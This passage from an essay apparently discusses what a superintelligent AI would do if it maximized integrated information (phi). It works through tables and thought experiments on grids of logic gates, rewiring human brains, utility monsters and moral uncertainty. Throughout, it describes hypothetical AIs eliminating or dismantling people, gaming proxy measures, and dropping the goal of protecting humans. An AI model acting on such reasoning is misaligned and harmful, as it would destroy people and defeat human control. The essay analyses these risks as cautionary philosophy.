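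This picture, if accepted, gives a strong reason to think that only conscious beings can be moral patients, because something that does not exist for itself has no point of view from which it could be wronged. But many people who reject the picture already hold this view, and the picture does not show that every conscious being is a moral patient.

IIT also does not support giving more moral weight to beings with more phi. A being with a larger cause-effect structure may exist more, but the claim that more existence is better is an ethical one, and ordinary cases count against it. According to IIT, even darkness and silence are rich experiences, so a man in agony and a man resting quietly might have structures of the same size. They would then exist to the same degree, although only the man in agony needs help.

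## What an optimizer would build under each rule

A superintelligence that only ranked existing beings by phi would choose badly among them if the ranking were wrong. It could do far more damage as an optimizer, a system that searches for whatever action makes some quantity as large as possible. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) looked for a goal that would keep its meaning however intelligent an AI became. Words such as "happy" and "good" come from human evolution, so a superintelligence might find that they have no exact definition. Physical quantities look safer. His candidates include the computing capacity of the universe, the fraction of its matter that forms one kind of organism, and its total consciousness, which, following Tononi, he took to be integrated information.

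Tegmark gives consciousness some priority, because a universe without it would have no meaning on most reasonable definitions. But he asks whether 10 billion people in unbearable suffering are better than 9 billion happy ones. If everyone has the same phi, an AI that maximizes total phi would value the suffering population about 11 per cent more.

He also warns that whatever exact quantity an AI maximizes, some other arrangement of our atoms will probably score higher, because humans are a historical accident, not the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics. The AI could therefore do better by eliminating us. This argument doesn't assume that the AI dislikes people, or even that phi is a bad measure of consciousness.

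### Protecting beings and producing them

Giving moral weight to existing beings does not commit an agent to increasing the total amount of moral weight in the world. For example, believing that each of their three children matters fully doesn't give parents a reason to have thirty.

An AI that used phi only to protect existing beings would have no reason to build XOR grids, but under the proportional rule it might cut the power to a hospital to keep a large one running. An AI that tried to increase total phi would build as many grids as it could, and it would need materials, energy and space that people are using.

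One way to rule this out is to deny that anyone has a duty to create new beings. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, cite the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, the AI would have no reason to create grids and a good reason not to, since creating them would harm people who already exist. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of the view also gives us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, which most people would reject. A weaker version gives existing people extra weight, but if a grid counts for 10,000 people, the AI would still have reason to build grids at the expense of existing people even if each of them counted ten times over.

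The slogan also doesn't help once a grid exists. Someone who wanted to draw an AI's protection away from a city could build a large grid elsewhere, and the AI would then have to treat the grid as more important than the city.

### A million gates

What the optimizer would build depends on how phi grows with size. As an invented example, suppose the AI has a million logic gates, and a grid of n gates has a phi of √n, the growth rate of simplified phi with the constant set to one. The AI can build one large grid or divide the gates among many separate ones.

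| Design | Phi of each grid | Total phi | Grids with a phi of at least 100 | Total capped weight | Total if phi were n² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grid of 1,000,000 gates | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 10¹² |
| 100 grids of 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 91 | 10¹⁰ |
| 10,000 grids of 100 | 10 | 100,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 10⁸ |
| 250,000 grids of 4 | 2 | 500,000 | 0 | 41,667 | 4 × 10⁶ |

Under the proportional rule, the AI would build many small grids instead of the giant one that Aaronson and Tononi argued about. Splitting a single grid of a million gates into grids of four multiplies the total phi by 500. In general, a million gates in grids of m gates each have a total phi of 1,000,000 ÷ √m, which rises as the grids shrink.

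Pairs of gates that copy each other do better still. Each pair has a simplified phi of 2 bits, so half a million pairs have a total of a million bits. No design can beat this, because simplified phi never exceeds the number of bits a system holds. The AI's ideal universe would therefore consist of pairs of gates that swap a 0 and a 1.

Tegmark's warning applies to a person by the same arithmetic. Suppose again that a woman's brain has a simplified phi of 1 billion bits, and that each of the 16 billion neurons in her cortex counts as one gate. If the AI could rewire those neurons into eight billion copying pairs, she would no longer exist, but the score would rise to 16 billion bits and the world would be better by the AI's measure.

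With a threshold of 100, the AI would make 100 grids of 10,000 gates, each just large enough to pass. Adding gates to a grid would add no value, and a grid with 9,999 gates would not count at all. The AI would therefore make only the beings whose status is most doubtful, since a slightly higher threshold would exclude them all.

With the threshold just above zero, an AI that gave every complex equal weight would have a reason to keep everyone in dreamless sleep. In that state a brain's main complex breaks up into many tiny ones, and the AI would count each of them as a subject.

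### When larger systems win

If phi grows in proportion to the number of gates, as it does in an expander, the total is a million however the AI divides the gates. If phi grows faster, one giant system has the highest total. If phi is n², for example, a single grid of all the gates scores 250,000 times as much as the grids of four combined.

*Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) compares many possible formulas and finds that most of the attractive ones can become arbitrarily large. In many systems, phi grows with the number of bits in the parts. But Tegmark (2014), in *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, calculates that a brain that worked as a Hopfield network, a standard model of memory, could hold only about 37 bits of integrated information. When he treats the brain's particles as a quantum system, the maximum falls to about 0.25 bits, and a larger system does no better.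 He concludes that the theory needs a further principle about information processing, not that people have almost no consciousness. An optimizer that used the uncorrected measure would build the smallest systems that reached the limit.

What the AI would build also depends on whether it runs out of space or gates first. If space runs out first, an expander's long wires become the limit, and the phi of an expander packed into a solid block grows only as the two-thirds power of the block's volume. A block with eight times the volume has four times the phi, so eight small blocks together score twice as much as one large block of the same total volume.

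Structure phi favors giant complexes much more strongly. Tononi and Boly give upper limits of 14 ibits for a complex of two units and about 5,000 for one of four. A million units could therefore have at most 7 million ibits as pairs, but about 1.25 billion as groups of four. The limit for a single complex of 1,024 units is roughly a 1 followed by 10³⁰⁷ zeros.

These are limits, not scores of actual devices, but Mayeux's ring of XOR gates shows the same pattern. By his formula, a ring of a million perfect gates has a structure phi with more than 37 billion digits. If the same gates were divided into 50,000 rings of 20, their total structure phi would have fewer than 150 digits, because each small ring has only about 400 distinctions to relate to one another.

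An AI using this measure would try to build the largest system that still counted as a single complex. It would also have a reason to wire people's brains together. How far it could go is unclear, because Tononi and Boly say that researchers still have to find out when a complex can grow large without breaking up. Under the 2025 revision, it would also have to add some noise, because perfect gates score zero.

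The best design might resemble part of a brain more than a grid of identical gates. Albantakis and colleagues report preliminary work suggesting that large, rich complexes are most likely to occur in lattices of units that compute different functions but share some of their inputs and outputs. Much of the back of the cortex seems to have this layout.

People still would not be safe, because the AI would want the lattice without the rest of the person, who has a body to feed and a prefrontal cortex that probably adds nothing to the score. It could instead cover a planet with organoids, small pieces of neural tissue, that copy the organization of the lattice. Tononi and Boly suggest that researchers may soon grow such organoids. They expect that the tissue could be highly conscious, mostly of space, even if it had no senses and could do nothing intelligent.

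### Caps and feelings

Capping each being's weight prevents a single giant from outweighing everyone, but it gives an optimizer even more reason to build small beings. Under the earlier formula, w = Φ ÷ (Φ + 10), the million-gate grid has a weight of about 1, while the grids of four have a combined weight of 41,667. Giants wouldn't regain the advantage even if phi grew faster with size, because no being's weight can exceed 1.

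The cap also has to suit the scale of the scores. If it uses raw ibits and the constant stays at 10, a computer memory cell with a structure phi of 2 ibits has a weight of one sixth. A terabyte of memory would then outweigh a trillion people. The AI could prevent this by setting the constant near the structure phi of a human brain. Its best plan would then be to find the smallest device that scores about as high as a person, even if it resembled a person in no other way, and make as many copies as possible.

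Maximizing weight under the valence-based rule would be a disaster, because a being in agony can have as much weight as a being in bliss. The AI would instead have to maximize how well lives go, counting suffering as negative. It would then choose Tegmark's 9 billion happy people over the 10 billion who suffer.

The optimizer might not keep the 9 billion people either, because people did not evolve to be happy. Shulman and Bostrom note that an animal can lose its whole reproductive future by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal is worth nearly as much. Natural selection may therefore have made pains more intense than pleasures. Boredom and tolerance also weaken most human pleasures. An engineer could build minds without these limits, with pleasures as strong as the worst torments. If IIT were right, such minds would need suitable hardware, but phi would matter only for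 making them conscious.

This outcome is easier to defend than a universe of copying pairs, because someone would enjoy it. But people would still lose everything to beings that use resources more efficiently, so improving the measure of value does not remove Tegmark's problem.

### Whether a diamond already has a high score

If ordinary solids had high scores, an AI could find enormous numbers of moral patients without building anything. A diamond looks like a good candidate because it is a regular three-dimensional lattice, with each carbon atom bonded to four others. A one-carat stone contains about 10²² atoms. If each atom behaved like an XOR gate, the weakest balanced cut would cross several hundred trillion atoms. The stone would then far outscore a brain with a billion bits, and a jeweller who split it would be dividing a being that the AI valued more than any person in the city.

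But atoms in a crystal do not behave like XOR gates. Tegmark argues that a solid is too integrated to be conscious. The atoms in an engine's piston move together, so knowing where one is tells you where all the others are. The piston therefore contains very little independent information, like a hard drive whose bits must be all zeros or all ones. He compares this to a seizure, in which vast numbers of neurons behave alike. A liquid has too little integration, because its atoms move fairly independently. He suggests that consciousness is greatest between these extremes, near a transition from a less ordered state to a more ordered one.

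Tononi and Boly also expect stones and planets to score low, but for a different reason. They think such things are either aggregates of much smaller complexes or have negligible phi. A rock looks cohesive to an observer, but that doesn't make it a single subject.

Both arguments make a high score for diamond unlikely, but neither is a calculation. Barrett and colleagues' objection about continuous systems also applies to vibrating atoms. An AI that added up everything above zero would still have to include the diamond's atoms somehow. An optimizer would probably treat the diamond mainly as carbon for building something with a higher score.

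### Utility monsters and digital minds

Nozick raised a similar problem for utilitarianism in 1974. He imagined "utility monsters", which gain far more happiness from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total happiness seems to have to sacrifice everyone else to them.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish super-beneficiaries from super-patients, which can be confused in this example. A super-beneficiary turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human can. A super-patient has a higher moral status than a human, so its pain counts for more than the same amount of human pain. Under the proportional rule, a large XOR grid is a super-patient, but nobody has shown that it has any well-being, whereas Nozick's utility monster enjoys the resources it takes.

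A large number of beings can together outweigh us, just as a single utility monster can. Derek Parfit thought it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but millions of additional lives are easy to imagine. Shulman and Bostrom accordingly count fast copying as one way digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this confuses one being that outweighs us with many that outweigh us together. The difference matters for phi because a cap on how much each being counts would remove the reason to build one giant grid, but not the reason to build many small ones.

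Shulman and Bostrom reach the same choice between giants and swarms without using phi. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind requires, building a vast number of tiny minds produces the most welfare. If it grows faster, a few enormous minds are better. Human-sized minds would be best only if this relationship happened to change near our size, which they consider somewhat unlikely.

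Copying software costs almost nothing, but according to integrated information theory, a simulated mind on an ordinary computer adds almost no consciousness, so an optimizer would have to build new hardware for each subject. Speed might still give machines a large advantage. If a human experience lasts about 30 milliseconds and a grid of gates enters a new state every nanosecond, the grid has 30 million experiences in the time a person has one. Phi measures integrated information at a single moment, so the optimizer would need a further rule to decide whether to add those moments up.

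Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get the rest. A utilitarian who adds up welfare would lose only about 0.01 per cent. Humans could still be very rich, because advanced technology would make the total so large.

With a swarm of copying pairs, the compromise lowers an AI's phi by 0.01 per cent too. But if the AI is building one giant ring, and the ring's structure phi grows as Mayeux's formula does, removing about 100 gates from a ring of a million would divide the score by a number with more than seven million digits. By the AI's measure, leaving people that share would destroy practically everything of value. If the AI used the logarithm of structure phi instead, the loss would be about 0.02 per cent. Whether humanity gets its share could therefore depend on the choice of scale, which IIT doesn't settle.

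### Raising the score without raising phi

So far we have assumed that the AI knows the true value of phi. In practice it would have to use proxies, and a proxy that works well for a doctor can fail badly for an optimizer.

Tegmark gives an example from evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sweetness because it was a good sign of useful food where they lived. People later invented diet drinks, which satisfy the taste without providing the energy. Contraceptives similarly let people satisfy the desire for sex without having children. In both cases, people wanted what the proxy rewarded and found easier ways to get it, which didn't require misunderstanding the biology.

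The perturbational complexity index would be just as easy to cheat. An engineer could attach small devices to an unconscious brain that respond to each magnetic pulse with a stored, irregular pattern. The index would rise, though the patient would feel nothing. Other proxies have similar loopholes. According to *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, one measure can be far larger than another when the parts of a system are correlated mainly through shared noise rather than their effects on one another. An AI rewarded for the larger value could feed the same noise to every part.

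The danger grows with the number of designs the AI considers. Suppose a proxy is usually accurate but gives a much too high score to one design in a billion. A doctor who uses it to test forty patients will almost certainly never see the error. An AI that searches a trillion designs will find about a thousand with inflated scores, and it will choose one of them because their scores are the highest.

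Using several proxies would help, as would accepting a proxy's score only for systems that closely resemble the human brains researchers tested it on. But the second restriction would remove most of phi's appeal as a measure that promised to work for anything. It would also exclude nearly every design that would interest an optimizer.

### Whether a superintelligence would reject the theory

A natural reply is that any superintelligence would notice that its theory recommends replacing humanity with pairs of gates and conclude that the theory is wrong. Aaronson reasons this way about the grid.

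Whether evidence against IIT would stop the AI from building grids depends on its goal. If the goal is to increase consciousness, and the AI uses IIT as its best theory of what consciousness is, such evidence gives it a reason to stop. But if its designers defined the goal as phi, the AI would still try to increase phi after learning that phi is not consciousness. Tegmark describes a standard argument that an AI will try to keep its present goal as it improves itself, because a future version with a different goal would be less likely to achieve the present one.

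Tegmark doubts that this argument always holds. He imagines an AI whose task is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then learns enough about the brain to conclude that there are no souls, so its goal no longer refers to anything. The same could happen with phi. Tegmark listed integrated information among quantities that are probably definable, but Barrett and Mediano deny that it is. An AI that agreed with them might abandon phi, or it might choose whichever version was easiest to increase.

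The ability to abandon a goal is not reassuring in itself, because we can't count on an AI to reject only the goals we would reject. Tegmark's example of contraceptives shows that people can understand what their genes "designed" them for and decide not to do it. An AI with the same freedom might give up the goal of protecting humans because it came to find that goal banal.

Even an AI that sincerely wanted to know what consciousness is might not share Aaronson's conclusion. He and Tononi knew the same facts about the grid, yet Tononi accepted that it was conscious. If IIT is right and the AI runs on an ordinary computer, it would also have no experience to check the axioms against, so to judge between Aaronson and Tononi it would have to rely on what people say about their own experience.

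### A small chance of an enormous value

A wiser AI might not commit itself to any one theory of consciousness. It could give each a probability and act on the average. This sounds cautious, but the arithmetic can be alarming. Suppose the AI thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that a certain grid is worth 10⁹ humans, and otherwise the grid is worth nothing. Its expected worth is

0.001 × 10⁹ = 10⁶ humans

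The AI would sacrifice a city of 900,000 people to save a grid that it is 99.9 per cent sure has no value. The grid would be worth less than one person only if the AI put the probability that it has value below one in a billion.

If the AI assigns the theory a lower probability, a builder can always compensate by making the system larger. Adding one gate to a ring of 40 multiplies Mayeux's lower limit on its structure phi by about 500, which is enough to offset a 500-fold drop in the probability. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, because the decision depends on whichever theory assigns the largest values, however improbable that theory is.

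The calculation also depends on an unstated choice of unit. Suppose the AI gives a 99.9 per cent probability to a rival theory on which the grid is worth a thousandth of a human. If it sets the value of a human at 1 under both theories, the grid has an expected value of about a million humans. If it sets the value of the grid at 1 instead, a human is worth 1,000 grids under the rival theory and almost nothing under IIT, for an expected value of about 999 grids, so the AI should save the human even though the probabilities haven't changed.

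A defender of the first calculation can reasonably argue that human experience is the natural unit, because it is the only kind anyone knows directly. But this assumes that a human life has the same value whichever theory of consciousness is true, and that only the grid's value changes.

The most direct way to keep very large values from dominating the AI's decisions is to limit how much value grids can have, and the limit has to apply to all grids together. If the limit were one human per grid, a grid with a 0.001 probability of having value could have an expected worth of a thousandth of a human, and a billion such grids could be worth a million humans. If all grids together could never be worth more than 100 humans, their expected worth at the same probability would be at most a tenth of a human.

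But a limit on total value is hard to justify for grids alone without already assuming they matter less. If the limit applies to everyone, it has ugly results when the population is large. Once the world was close to the limit, saving another child would add almost nothing. A similar limit on how bad things can get would mean that, after enough people had been tortured, torturing one more would hardly matter.

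The AI could instead rescale each theory's values so that the best available option is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, then weight each theory by its probability. If the choice is between a city and a grid, and IIT has a probability of 0.001, the grid scores 0.001 and the city, which the rival theory ranks higher, scores 0.999. The AI would build the city. Shulman and Bostrom discuss similar methods for combining the preferences of different agents, and they object that a thermostat's preferences might count as much as a complex mind's. Theories face a similar problem, because one that describes a catastrophe would count no more than an equally probable one that describes a slight inconvenience. Adding an extreme option to the list can also change the result.

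The AI could also divide its resources instead of putting them all to one use. If it gave IIT a probability of 0.001, it might spend 1,000 of its million gates on grids and leave the rest for other purposes. Shulman and Bostrom favour something similar under moral uncertainty. They think setting aside at least some resources for existing humans is more plausible than staking everything on one theory, even if giving everything to super-beneficiaries would probably be better. Dividing resources looks much safer than taking an average, because even a small share of a technologically advanced future could support humanity in comfort.

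A firm rule against killing people or taking what they need would protect them at any probability, because it does not depend on a sum. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that such rules do not settle every conflict. If grids or digital minds have strong moral claims, they could still compete with humans for public aid and natural resources without violating anyone's rights. The rule would keep the AI from dismantling a city for its atoms, but it would not determine who should get the uninhabited planets.
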